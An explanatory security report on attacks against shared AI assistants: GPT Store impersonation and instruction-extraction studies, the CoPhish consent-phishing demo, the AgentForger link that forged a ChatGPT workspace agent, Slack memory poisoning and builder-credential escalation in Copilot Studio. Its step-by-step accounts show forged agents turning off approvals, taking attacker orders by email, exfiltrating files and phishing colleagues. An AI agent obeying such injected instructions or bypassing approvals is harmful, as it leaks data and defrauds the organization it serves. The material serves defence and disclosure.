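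Tao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's display could help the attacker. They configured a GPT to fetch material from a page they had chosen on GitHub, where anyone can post code. The conversation showed only that ChatGPT was talking to github.com, which would probably reassure a user. In another example, the GPT added the attacker's keywords to the user's web search so that the results would include a site the attacker wanted. A row of full stops before the keywords hid them.

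### How a stranger's GPT comes to look official

When Antebi and colleagues wrote, a builder who wanted to stay anonymous could not list a GPT in the store but could share it by link. The link opened a page much like that of a listed GPT, so users could easily assume the GPT came from the store. OpenAI could still identify the builder from the credit card used to pay for the account, unless the card details were false.

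A builder can also imitate a well-known app's name. For *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024), Xie, Hou and colleagues wrote a program that varied the names of the top 1,000 apps, for example by adding "Pro", an emoji or different punctuation. It found 5,834 possible imitations in data from the GPT Store.

Many of these may be innocent. In a smaller trial with ten popular names, the program found 206 candidates, and 106 of them matched "Python", an obvious name for a programming assistant. So the researchers also looked at how the apps behaved. Across six stores they counted 3,509 apps with imitative names and 9,575 clones, which copy what another app does. After checking samples, they judged 18.7% of the imitators and 4.9% of the clones to be malicious. The offences ranged from phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets) to aggressive advertising. These percentages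 apply to apps that already looked suspicious, so they don't measure how common malicious apps were across the stores.

Cloning a GPT is easy if its instructions leak. Most GPTs' instructions were easy to access, which *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) linked to considerable plagiarism among GPTs. An impostor could copy an honest expenses GPT, change the account number and publish the copy under a similar name. The copy would answer nearly every question as well as the original.

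One test that Xie and colleagues used would flag such a copy, because it looks for pairs of GPTs whose instructions are at least 95% the same but not identical. In a text of 1,000 characters, that allows up to 50 changes, and a new account number needs far fewer. However, the test requires access to both sets of instructions, and it doesn't show which of the two account numbers is right.

A GPT's popularity can mislead users too. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed that a GPT called "Scientific Calculator" went from no conversations to 25,000 on a single day in March 2024 but gained fewer than 50 reviews. They suspected somebody had used automated scripts to raise its ranking. The store ranked GPTs partly by conversation count, so an inflated count could have put a stranger's GPT in front of more people and made it look well tested.

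OpenAI asks for some evidence of identity. To publish a GPT to everyone, a builder may have to complete a profile, and any website it shows must be on a domain the builder has proved they own. This prevents a builder from claiming a bank's web address as their own, but a dishonest builder can pass the check by buying a domain.

### Why extraction rates don't measure poisoning

The most striking results come from tests in which the user is the attacker. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tried to extract the instructions and files of 216 GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by others, allowing three attempts at each. Su and colleagues ran automated attacks on 1,000 GPTs from the store, favouring those that could run code or handle files. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities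 in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, took a random 5% sample of a larger collection and tested the 14,904 GPTs they could still open. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported results for the store's most popular GPTs.

| Study | GPTs tested | Revealed their instructions | Revealed their knowledge files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | 97.2% | 100% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | 92% | 41.2% |
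| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 14,904 | 92–93% | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | The most popular | 80.2% | 100% |

The figures for files are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues counted only the 24 GPTs in their sample that had files, while Su and colleagues gave the number of leaks as a share of all 1,000 GPTs.

In each of these tests, an attacker types a request into their own conversation and the GPT replies with text that its builder wanted to keep private. This gives the attacker a copy without changing the original, so if an employee opens the same GPT a minute later, its instructions and account number are the same as before. A 100% extraction rate shows that attackers can read a GPT's files, but not whether they can write to them.

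Other results in these studies have names that sound more like poisoning. Su and colleagues report "target hijacking" in 94.6% of the GPTs they tested. In one example, they told a GPT to answer every request with the same sentence, and it did, but only in their own conversation.

Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 91.22% of the GPTs they tested produced phishing material when asked for it with prompts designed to get around the safeguards. This figure does not measure how many GPTs tried to deceive their users. The researchers ran seven such tests, and 31.36% of the GPTs failed all of them. Popular GPTs were not reliably safer, and some of OpenAI's own models were open to several of the same attacks. The study gives good evidence that builders had done little to protect their GPTs against hostile users, but it did not look for hostile builders.

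Wu and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can only type, those who control a web page or outside service that the GPT reads, and those who can add a file. Someone who controls a web page could affect honest users, whose GPTs may read the same page, but the researchers didn't measure how often this would produce a false answer.

Su and colleagues found that GPTs opened by different users ran in separate containers, or isolated computing environments, which is further evidence that a file altered in one person's chat stays there. But GPTs that the same person opened around the same time shared a container, and the last one opened could read the others' files. If an employee had opened a stranger's GPT alongside the company's expenses GPT in 2024, the stranger's GPT might have been able to read the company's files. The researchers demonstrated only reading, so it is unclear whether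 the stranger's GPT could also have altered the copies the employee was using.

The studies disagree somewhat about whether builders can prevent leaks by telling a GPT to refuse. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs with protective wording, repeated their earlier attacks and found that the wording helped. Yu and colleagues had four experts attack GPTs protected by a popular defensive instruction, with up to ten attempts each. All four got the file whether or not the GPT could run code. They also all got the instructions when it could run code, but only one did when it couldn't. The studies' results may differ because Yu and colleagues' experts could invent new attacks when the old ones failed. A builder who wants to keep a file private would do better not to upload it.

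### What researchers found in the store

Su and colleagues looked for GPTs that sent people to malicious websites and found none in their sample of 1,000. To show that such an attack was possible, they made a GPT that gave users innocent-looking links to gambling sites, and switched it off after taking screenshots.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched the GPT Store every two weeks between March and October 2024, using 10,000 common English words as search terms, and collected details of 755,297 GPTs. It checked the web domains in those details against dozens of security companies' ratings and counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies had labelled it that way. It found 50 such domains across 446 GPTs.

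That is about 0.06% of the GPTs they collected. At this rate, about 55% of random samples of 1,000 GPTs would contain none of these. The two studies are therefore compatible, although Su and colleagues did not choose their GPTs at random and looked for harmful redirects rather than domains in a GPT's public details.

Two builders in Shen and colleagues' study show how the attacks worked. One made 21 GPTs with names and descriptions aimed at people interested in artificial intelligence, quantum computing or cryptocurrency. The descriptions promised high profits and used arrows to point readers toward the builder's website. The security companies rated that address harmless, but it forwarded visitors to a suspected phishing site. The other builder made 80 GPTs with ordinary names, such as a logo creator and a coding assistant, and their pages linked to a site that the security companies had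 labelled as malware. People had 139,435 interactions with GPTs connected to this site. Nobody knows how many people clicked the link or were harmed.

This is the best evidence that hostile builders used the store against the public. The danger lay in links on the GPTs' pages, so it doesn't show that the builders poisoned answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a GPT with a harmless description and no suspicious domain. A stranger's expenses GPT with a false account number could be missed this way. To find one, somebody would have to question the GPTs directly, and the researchers estimated that asking every GPT just one question would take four to six years with their four accounts.

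The same study also identified 2,051 GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, for example by offering gambling tips or ways to evade software that detects AI-written text. Their names, descriptions or suggested questions revealed their purpose, so most of their users presumably got what they were looking for. Adding these GPTs to the 446 would greatly overstate how many were built to deceive people.

### What review before publication can catch

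According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI policed the store with human reviewers and user reports as well as automatic checks. The reviews stopped some attacks. Antebi and colleagues report that they got past many of the defences, but that OpenAI flagged and removed some of their attempts.

Other GPTs stayed in the store for months. On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI, and 1,316 (73%) were gone two weeks later. OpenAI could evidently act quickly once someone identified the GPTs. But five builders made new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had taken down, and one of them had simply dropped the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name.

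A stricter review might have caught more. Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the complete configuration of each of their malicious GPTs and asked it to look for harmful code, misleading content and threats to privacy. It identified the attack every time. When they showed it only transcripts of conversations, it missed the attempts to steal information, presumably because a sympathetic chat looks harmless without the configuration, which shows where the messages go.

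These results come from a handful of GPTs that the researchers built themselves and did not try to disguise from a reviewer. The paper doesn't report how often the check would wrongly flag a harmless GPT. With hundreds of thousands of GPTs in the store, even a 1% false-alarm rate would have given reviewers thousands of harmless GPTs to examine.

Reviewers would probably miss a false account number even if the review were stricter. They might catch an impostor by asking whether the builder represents the company named, but the company is more likely to know.

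OpenAI doesn't describe a new review when a builder updates a published GPT, so the builder could start with an honest version, wait for good ratings and then add the false number. Reviewing every update would catch this, but it would miss changes on a server that supplies an action's answers. A website link can also lead to a different page after a reviewer has tested it.

Public GPTs must have a valid privacy policy link for each public action. The link is easy to check automatically, but users learn little from it about what happens to their messages. *An In Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) compared the data that actions collected with their policies and found that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed their data collection.

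### CoPhish: a deceptive agent on a Microsoft address

A stranger's assistant looks more trustworthy when its web address belongs to a well-known company. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated this with a Copilot Studio agent. Microsoft gives such agents an optional demo page on one of its own domains, which a visitor could easily mistake for an official Copilot service.

The attack targets the step where a user allows an application to act on their behalf. Microsoft's login system shows the user which permissions the application requests. If the user accepts, the system issues a token, a digital key that lets the application use those permissions without the user's password. In consent phishing, an attacker tricks the user into accepting.

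In Datadog's demonstration, the attack went as follows.

1. The attacker builds an agent and sets its "Login" button to request permissions for an application that the attacker controls.
2. The victim receives a link to the agent's page, sees a genuine Microsoft address and clicks "Login".
3. The victim accepts the permissions, receives a code from a genuine Microsoft service and enters it in the chat.
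4. The agent receives the token and secretly sends a copy to the attacker.

The victim can then chat with the agent as normal. The token travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker, so the victim's web traffic shows no connection to the attacker's address. An outsider can build the agent in their own Microsoft environment, so the attack doesn't depend on how a company shares its agents internally.

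How much the attacker gains depends on the victim's role. An ordinary employee can grant certain permissions only to an application registered inside the company, so the attacker first needs access to an account there. Administrators with certain roles can approve any application, including one registered outside the company.

In July 2025, Microsoft changed its default policy so that ordinary users needed an administrator's approval to give applications access to SharePoint and OneDrive files. When Datadog published its findings on October 20, Microsoft had already announced that it would tighten the policy further at the end of that month.

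| Victim | What they could grant after July 2025 | What they could grant under the late October policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee, to an internal application | Email, chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks, among others | OneNote, but no longer email, chats or calendars |
| Application administrator, to any application | Any permission to act on their behalf | The same |

TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the technique, called it social engineering and said it would work on addressing it. Social engineering means manipulating people rather than breaking software, and the description is fair because the victim has to accept the request. But the Microsoft web address helps persuade the victim, and Microsoft controls what appears there.

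The October policy greatly reduces what an attacker can get from an ordinary employee, but it doesn't protect administrators or control where an agent's "Login" button leads. Datadog Security Labs points out that the builder could set the button to open any web address. A fake page asking for a password would therefore still be possible unless Microsoft has also restricted the button. Datadog advises companies to set a consent policy stricter than the default and to stop ordinary users from registering new applications.

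Datadog's own account of the technique describes a demonstration with a test user and reports no victims, although SC Media's headline, *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign*, suggests that criminals were already using it. Attackers have used consent phishing for years, so the new element is the Copilot Studio page in front of it.

CoPhish steals access and doesn't alter an assistant's answers, but an attacker could use that access to poison other assistants' answers. An administrator who accepted the malicious request could let the attacker edit SharePoint files, including any that the company's real agents consult.

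## ChatGPT workspace agents and the AgentForger flaw

A workspace agent is a shared assistant that can also start work without anyone asking it a question. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented these agents on April 22 as an evolution of custom GPTs. A month later, OpenAI moved them from preview to general availability on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

Like a custom GPT, a workspace agent has instructions, files and tools. It also has a memory, and it runs on OpenAI's servers, so it can keep working after its builder has logged off. People can ask it questions in ChatGPT or in Slack, a workplace chat service. It can also run on a schedule, or another program can start it. OpenAI's product team has an agent that answers employees' questions in Slack and files a ticket when it finds a new problem. The company's accounting team has one that prepares month-end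 journal entries and reconciliations.

Scheduled messages can spread a poisoned answer to more people. A custom GPT gives out a false account number only when somebody asks for it. If the expenses assistant were instead a workspace agent that reminded staff every month to return unspent travel advances, a single reminder would send the false number to all 400 employees, including those who would never have asked.

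According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can keep an agent private, open it to anyone in the company who has the link, or list it in the company's directory. OpenAI doesn't mention a permission like the "Can edit" setting for custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether a builder can appoint another editor. Administrators decide which roles may create, edit and duplicate agents, and they should check whether these permissions let one builder change another's agent. Changes to a live agent take effect when the builder selects "Update". OpenAI describes no built-in approval by a second person and leaves review rules to administrators.

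### Two ways to log in

A workspace agent often needs an account in another system, such as SharePoint or Outlook. For each app, the builder chooses whose account the agent will use.

| | End-user account | Agent-owned account |
|---|---|---|
| Who logs in | Each person who runs the agent | The builder, once, for everybody |
| What the agent can reach | Whatever that person can reach | Whatever the connected account can reach |
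| Whose name its actions carry | That person's | The connected account's |
| Works in Slack | No | Yes |

An agent-owned account is a shared connection. Slack requires one because it can't pause a run while each person logs in, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains. A builder who wants an agent to answer in Slack therefore has to switch all the agent's apps to shared connections.

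The choice of account affects whose writing can influence an answer. If the expenses agent searches Outlook through end-user accounts, it searches the mailbox of the person asking, so a false message in one employee's inbox can mislead only that employee. If it uses the builder's account, it searches the builder's mailbox for everybody. Anyone who can email the builder, including an outsider, might get a false account number into answers for the whole company.

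An agent connected through its builder's own account carries the same risk as a custom GPT whose action uses the builder's key. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or perform actions as its creator. Suppose the builder connects the agent to SharePoint with a login that can edit the travel policy. A colleague who can only read the policy asks the agent to "correct" the account number in it. If the connection allows edits, the agent changes the document under the builder's name, and everyone who asks afterward gets the false number.

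Nobody has reported such an incident, but the scenario follows from OpenAI's warning. In it, someone could poison the answers without permission to edit either the agent or the file.

OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to no individual, and to give it only the access the agent needs. A service account that can read the travel policy but not edit it would prevent this attack. Administrators can also block employees from publishing agents that use agent-owned connections, while still letting them build and publish other agents. It is less clear whether this restriction covers agents that builders share by link rather than list in the directory.

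### What approvals and constraints cover

By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before every write action, such as sending an email or editing a file. The builder can change this to "Never ask" or, in some apps, set a rule for each kind of action.

Approval works well when the agent attempts something an honest user doesn't expect. If a hidden instruction in a document tells the agent to email a file to a stranger, the user can refuse. Approval works less well against the colleague who asked the agent to change the travel policy, because ChatGPT presumably sends the approval request to the person running the agent, so the attacker would approve their own edit. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify who approves an action when the agent runs on a schedule or answers in a Slack channel.

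Approvals don't stop false answers either. An agent that reads a wrong account number and repeats it in a chat hasn't performed a write action, so it doesn't ask for approval.

Builders can also limit how an agent uses an app, for example by restricting it to one Google Doc or allowing it to email only addresses at the company's own domain. Administrators can impose similar limits on the whole workspace. An expenses agent that can read only the finance department's document is harder to mislead, because a false policy saved elsewhere in Drive won't reach it through that connection. But these limits apply to the agent's requests and don't filter what the app sends back, so if somebody changes a number in the permitted document, the agent will still receive the changed number.

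### Memory in a Slack channel

Unlike custom GPTs, workspace agents can remember what people have told them. OpenAI promotes this as an advantage, because teams can correct an agent in conversation and it gets better as they use it.

OpenAI says that an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and doesn't combine the two. An employee who gives the agent a false correction in ChatGPT, such as a wrong account number, should therefore affect only their own later answers. In Slack, the same correction could affect answers for everyone in the channel because they share the memory.

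Suppose an employee writes in the travel channel that finance has changed its bank account and asks the agent to remember the new number. A week later, a colleague in the same channel asks where to return an advance. The attack works only if the agent saved the false number, retrieves it for this question and uses it instead of the number in the travel policy. OpenAI doesn't explain how an agent selects what to save, or which source it follows when its memory and its files conflict.

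OpenAI says built-in safeguards help agents follow their instructions when they encounter misleading external content, including prompt injection. Those safeguards may not help here, because the false statement looks like an ordinary correction from a channel member.

This would do less damage than a change to the agent's instructions. If 60 of the 400 employees belong to the travel channel and each asks one question a month, the false number could affect at most 60 answers a month. The same agent has a separate memory in other channels, so its answers there would be unaffected.

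The attacker would also take more risk than someone who quietly edits a file, because the false correction appears in the channel under their name, where somebody from finance might see it and object. People who join the channel later are less likely to scroll back to it. OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting the Slack message also removes what the agent has saved. Its help page also doesn't explain how members can read or correct the channel's memory, although its compliance logs record when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory.

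An honest mistake could spread in the same way. Builders can set an agent to respond to every message in a channel or only to those that mention it. An agent that responds to everything presumably has more chances to save a guess or a joke as fact.

It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. OpenAI documents the memory's scope but reports no test of one member influencing another's answers, and the security company Zenity's published tests of workspace agents don't include one either. Research on ordinary ChatGPT gives some reason for concern. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes how the security company Radware used a malicious command designed to stay in ChatGPT's memory and keep working in later conversations. OpenAI fixed that problem on December 16, 2025, four months before it launched workspace agents, so the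 research doesn't show how a Slack channel's memory behaves.

A company could test whether the agent carries memories from one user to another by having one employee ask it to remember a harmless invented fact and another ask about that fact the next day.

### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

The best-documented attack on workspace agents used the page where employees build them. Zenity Labs disclosed the flaw, which it called AgentForger, on July 23, 2026. The lab is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents.

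AgentForger was a form of cross-site request forgery, an old type of attack on websites. A browser that is logged in to a site sends it requests under the user's name. If the site doesn't check that the user intended a request, an attacker can hide one behind a link for the user to click. This usually causes a single unwanted action, such as a changed setting, but AgentForger let an attacker create a whole agent.

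Employees normally build a workspace agent by describing it in a chat. They then review the draft, connect apps, decide which actions need approval, test the agent and publish it. Zenity Labs found that an attacker could put the opening instructions in a link to the building page, and that the page submitted them as soon as it loaded.

1. The attacker emails an employee a link to ChatGPT's real web address. In the demonstration, the email offered a template for a time-saving agent.
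2. The employee clicks, and the building page opens in their logged-in session and starts following the attacker's instructions.
3. It creates an agent, attaches apps that the employee had already connected to ChatGPT and turns off approvals.
4. It publishes the agent, schedules it and starts a first run in preview mode.
5. On each run, the agent checks the employee's mailbox for orders from the attacker, carries them out and emails back the results.

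Previewing sounds like a harmless rehearsal, but the preview used the employee's real accounts and the approval settings that the attacker had just chosen.

The agent checked for orders every five minutes because Zenity Labs had the page set up several hourly schedules, spaced five minutes apart. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* counts twelve of them. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) mentions an hourly schedule, which matches how often each one ran. The employee didn't need to click again or keep ChatGPT open.

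Unlike CoPhish, AgentForger needed only a click from the employee, who had already approved the app connections for ordinary use. The attack worked only if the employee was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to workspace agents and had at least one app connected. OpenAI had left workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, so the flaw didn't expose every company that used ChatGPT.

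### What the forged agent did

Zenity Labs then emailed the agent a series of tasks. The agent mapped the test organization's people, roles, projects and Slack channels. It searched Drive, SharePoint and Outlook and found a confidential term sheet, a board presentation about planned job cuts and a list of employees with their pay. It also found a password in Slack. It emailed the results of each task to the attacker.

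Other tasks used the employee's identity. The agent sent colleagues a Teams message asking them to confirm their login details on a fake Microsoft page. Zenity Labs also tested a request to approve a $242,500 bank transfer. Colleagues would have had more reason to trust these messages than an outsider's email because they came from a coworker's account.

These demonstrations come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and they don't show how often employees would click the link or believe the messages. But Zenity Labs describes the steps in detail, and OpenAI accepted the report and changed its product, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

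The claim that nobody could see the agent is weaker. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the agent completely invisible to the victim's organization when certain conditions are met. But the link opened the agent-building page in the employee's own browser, and the new agent would presumably appear in ChatGPT's list of the agents that employee had built. Zenity itself says in its product material that a forged agent shows up in Zenity's inventory of a company's agents like any other, with the attacker's instructions and schedule. An administrator who checked could therefore find the agent, though an employee could easily overlook it.

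### The fix and the statement on abuse

Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on June 8. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) explains that OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instructions. The public learned of the flaw more than six weeks later.

Zenity Labs blames the flaw on two weaknesses. The agent-building page acted on instructions from a link without asking the user, and those instructions could turn off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. Removing the instructions from the link addresses the first weakness. Published accounts of the fix don't mention a change to the second, so an attacker who found another way to give the page instructions might still be able to turn approvals off.

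The fix also wouldn't by itself delete an already forged agent, which could have kept running on its schedule until the employee or an administrator removed it.

Zenity says there is no evidence that criminals exploited the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports the same but doesn't attribute this to OpenAI or explain what anyone checked. Workspace agents had been available for less than seven weeks when OpenAI fixed the flaw, which limited the time attackers had to exploit it. A company that used them then can check for unfamiliar agents created before June 8, particularly ones that have approvals turned off and are scheduled to run often.

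The Hacker News also reports that OpenAI is retiring Agent Builder on November 30, 2026. The name seems to refer to a separate drag-and-drop tool, so the date probably doesn't apply to workspace agents.

### What would have exposed other employees

AgentForger created a new hostile agent and didn't alter one that colleagues already used. If the company had an expenses assistant, the click didn't change its instructions or files.

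Zenity Labs says that the forged agent went live but doesn't say who else could open it. An agent can read one employee's mail and take orders from an attacker without having any other users. The attacker would have needed a further step to give the employee's colleagues false answers.

| Further step | What it would have required | Did Zenity demonstrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share the forged agent with colleagues | The employee's permission to share or publish it, and colleagues who chose to use it | No |
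| Change an agent the employee had already shared | A way to make the building page open and update an existing agent | No |
| Rewrite a document that a shared assistant reads | The employee's right to edit that document | No, the published tests read files but didn't change them |
| Forge agents under colleagues' accounts | A click from each colleague, who also had to meet the conditions for the attack | Zenity says so, but its technical posts don't show it |

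The first step looks feasible because the attacker wrote the agent's instructions and could have included a false account number. The agent could also send Teams messages as the employee, so it might have recommended itself to colleagues as the new expenses assistant. Company restrictions on who can publish agents would have made this harder, at least for agents in the directory.

The link opened a page for creating new agents. Changing an existing agent would have reached people who already trusted it, but Zenity Labs did not show that the same instructions could have found and updated one.

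Rewriting a document required the least help from anyone else. The forged agent could already reach SharePoint and Drive through the employee's account. If that account could edit the travel policy, and the agent's connection allowed edits without approval, one emailed instruction might have been enough to replace the bank account number in it. Any assistant that used the policy could then have repeated the false number, including one built by another department or in another company's product. Deleting the forged agent would not have restored the correct number.

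Zenity says in its announcement that phishing messages from a forged agent "created additional compromised agents". The technical posts describe messages leading to a fake login page but don't show a second forged agent. If the attack spread this way, each colleague who clicked would have given the attacker another agent and another set of files to search or change.

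## Copilot Studio agents that run with their builder's access

A Copilot Studio agent can change records, send email and start automated jobs in other systems. If it does so through its builder's account, everyone who chats with it can use some of the builder's access, as with some custom GPTs and workspace agents. A dishonest editor can then make the agent do things that neither the editor nor the user has permission to do.

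### Who can chat and who can co-author

Every agent belongs to an environment, a container in Microsoft's Power Platform that holds agents along with their data and connections. Administrators set security rules for each environment, so a company might keep one for experiments and another for the agents its staff rely on.

Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* describes two main kinds of access. Chat permission lets people use the agent, and a builder can give it to individuals, security groups or the whole organization. Co-author permission lets people edit the agent. A builder can give it only to named individuals in the organization, who each need the Environment Maker role, which lets them build agents in the same environment.

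The rule about named individuals keeps the list of editors shorter than it might be for a custom GPT, which a builder can open to a whole group of editors at once. Analysts who only want an agent's usage figures can have the Analytics Viewer role, so the builder doesn't have to make them editors.

### What a co-author can change without approval

A co-author can view, edit, configure, share and publish the agent, but can't delete it. In the expenses assistant, a co-author could replace the bank account number in the instructions and publish the change immediately. Microsoft doesn't describe any step where the owner or another co-author approves the change.

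When several people edit an agent at once, Copilot Studio shows who is working on each topic (a scripted path that a conversation can follow) and stops co-authors from saving over each other's changes to it. This prevents accidental overwrites, but a co-author can still change a topic that nobody else has open.

Co-authors can also decide who else edits the agent. Any co-author can remove the others, but not the owner, so a dishonest one could shut out the colleagues most likely to notice a change. Adding an accomplice is harder if that person lacks the Environment Maker role, because a system administrator has to assign it.

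Co-authors don't automatically get the right to edit an agent's flows, which are automated series of steps built in Microsoft's Power Automate. A flow's owner has to share it separately. But a co-author without access to a flow can still run it from the agent's test panel. If the flow sends a payment request, a dishonest co-author might be able to send one without publishing anything.

Some companies require a second person to approve an agent. A builder who wants to offer an agent to the whole organization in Microsoft 365 Copilot needs approval from a Teams administrator, according to a setup guide by the software company C1. It is less clear whether the administrator would see later changes to the agent's instructions. Companies can also use a pipeline that requires approval before an agent moves from testing to live use, but they have to set this up themselves.

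In October 2026, Microsoft extended similar sharing to agents on its newer Copilot harness, the software that runs the model and its tools (Microsoft, 2026). Co-authors there are called editors and have the same rights to edit, share and publish. A new Agent Viewer role lets a colleague see an agent's analytics and test results but not change anything.

### How builder login works

Microsoft calls this arrangement "maker-provided credentials" and used to call it "agent author authentication". Suppose a payroll clerk builds the expenses agent and wants it to look up and correct the bank accounts where the company sends reimbursements.

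1. The clerk adds a tool for the payroll system and signs in, which creates a connection.
2. In the tool's settings, under "Credentials to use", the clerk selects "Maker-provided credentials" and publishes the agent.
3. An employee asks a question, and the model selects the tool and fills in the details of the request.
4. The agent sends the request over the clerk's connection. The payroll system checks what the clerk may do and carries it out.
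5. The agent gives the employee the result.

The employee never sees the clerk's password and doesn't need an account in the payroll system. Microsoft explains in its training material for builders that the agent performs such actions "as you", even when somebody else is chatting with it. The payroll system's records would therefore probably name the clerk.

End-user login changes steps 2 to 4. The agent asks the employee to sign in and sends the request under the employee's own account. Microsoft notes that if the employee lacks permission to change a record, the payroll system rejects the request.

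### From a false answer to an unauthorized action

Under builder login, the payroll system can no longer distinguish the clerk from the 400 employees who use the agent. Only the way the clerk set up the agent keeps employees away from other people's records. For example, the clerk may have instructed it to look up only the person asking, but a co-author can rewrite that instruction.

Say the co-author works in the travel team and has no access to payroll. Ordinary employees can't change payroll records either and have to send the clerk a form. The co-author adds an instruction that whenever somebody asks about a travel advance, the agent should also replace that person's bank account with the co-author's. If each employee asks one such question a month and the model follows the instruction 90% of the time, the agent redirects twelve people's reimbursements a day:

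400 × 0.9 ÷ 30 = 12

The employees still get a correct answer about their advances, so they have no reason to complain until a reimbursement fails to arrive. An investigator who opens the payroll records will find the clerk's name beside every change. With end-user login, the payroll system would have refused all twelve changes.

The following table applies four bad edits to this invented company.

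| The edited instructions tell the agent to | End-user login | Builder login |
|---|---|---|
| Give a false account number for returned advances | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Show a colleague's payroll record | Payroll system refuses | Agent shows it |
| Change the asker's bank account | Payroll system refuses | Agent changes it |
| Email finance with a false request | Email comes from the asker | Email comes from the clerk |

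The first row is the same in both columns because a false answer requires no permission in another system. The edit in the last row works only if the agent has an email tool. End-user login doesn't prevent it, and the clerk's name would make the request more convincing because finance expects to hear from payroll.

What a co-author can do depends on which tools the builder connected. Builders share connections separately from agents, so a co-author who wants to add a tool would probably have to sign in with their own account. A tool that already runs on the builder's connection gives the co-author more access, especially if the builder connected more than the agent needs. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, adding a whole connector lets the agent use every operation it offers, while adding individual actions permits only those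 actions. If the clerk had added only the action that looks up an account, the co-author's instruction to replace accounts would have failed.

### BeyondTrust's case against builder credentials

BeyondTrust sells software for controlling powerful accounts. Its Phantom Labs research team spent months figuring out how Copilot Studio works internally. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* describes a product that Microsoft built largely from older services.

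An agent gets an identity by registering as an application in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, which lets it act for a signed-in user or on its own in the background. Its instructions and tool details are stored in Dataverse, the environment's database. Requests to outside systems pass through connectors, which predate the agents, and through a gateway that translates each request for the receiving service. The researchers inferred the gateway's role from login records and from permissions that Microsoft had granted in advance.

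They had worried that an intruder could move between agents stored in the same database, but they found that Dataverse controls access row by row. Because the agents' instructions are also stored there, an administrator with the right to edit those rows could presumably alter an agent without being one of its co-authors.

BeyondTrust calls builder credentials an "anti-pattern", a common design that causes predictable trouble. Its example is an agent that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. The builder can see every ticket, so anyone in the Slack workspace can ask about them, including subcontractors with guest accounts who would normally see only a few channels. The company loses control over who can read its tickets, even though everyone has used the product as intended.

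In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart adds that the builder often has far more access than the people using the agent. He also worries that an attacker could use prompt injection to direct an agent that has the builder's rights, so the attacker might not need to be a co-author, or even an employee.

The argument about how builder login works is sound, and Microsoft agrees with much of it. In a February 2026 post on common agent setup mistakes, Microsoft warned that every user inherits the builder's permissions, which can become a way to gain higher privileges. There is less evidence about how often builder login causes harm. BeyondTrust says its researchers see the flaw "time and again" but gives no count, and the Jira agent is hypothetical.

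Builder credentials seem best described as a hazardous option rather than a fault in every agent that uses them. An agent that reads a public weather service through its builder's account gives its users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but the payroll agent gives 400 people and every co-author access to records that only a clerk should change.

### Which tools start with the builder's login

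Sources disagree somewhat on whether builders have to choose this option or get it automatically. Maxwell-Stewart says that Copilot Studio defaults to the builder's credentials for a tool's connection, while BeyondTrust says only that it "often" does.

Microsoft's February post seems to support both sides on whose credentials tools use by default. In explaining why agents end up with the builder's login, Microsoft says that this login is the default for certain tools. A few lines later, Microsoft says that Copilot Studio sets tools to use the end user's credentials by default and warns builders who change this.

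The documentation for individual tools largely resolves the conflict. According to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools*, ordinary connectors, such as those for SharePoint or Salesforce, use the user's login by default. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio* already gave the same default in early 2025, so this isn't a recent correction.

One builder's experience also suggests that the builder's credentials are not the default. On a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent that was supposed to use his own read-only access to ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests, to answer colleagues' questions. He couldn't get it to work until a coworker told him to change the tool's setting to "Maker-provided credentials".

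Two other features do use the builder's login by default. One is computer use, a preview feature that lets an agent operate a Windows computer by clicking and typing. Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with the default setting can act with the builder's access on that machine. The other is the older kind of event trigger, which starts an agent when something happens in another system, such as an email arriving. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that this kind can use only the builder's credentials. Builders see a warning before they publish.

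| Feature | Login it starts with | Can the builder change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connector tool | End user's | Yes |
| MCP server | Probably the end user's | Yes |
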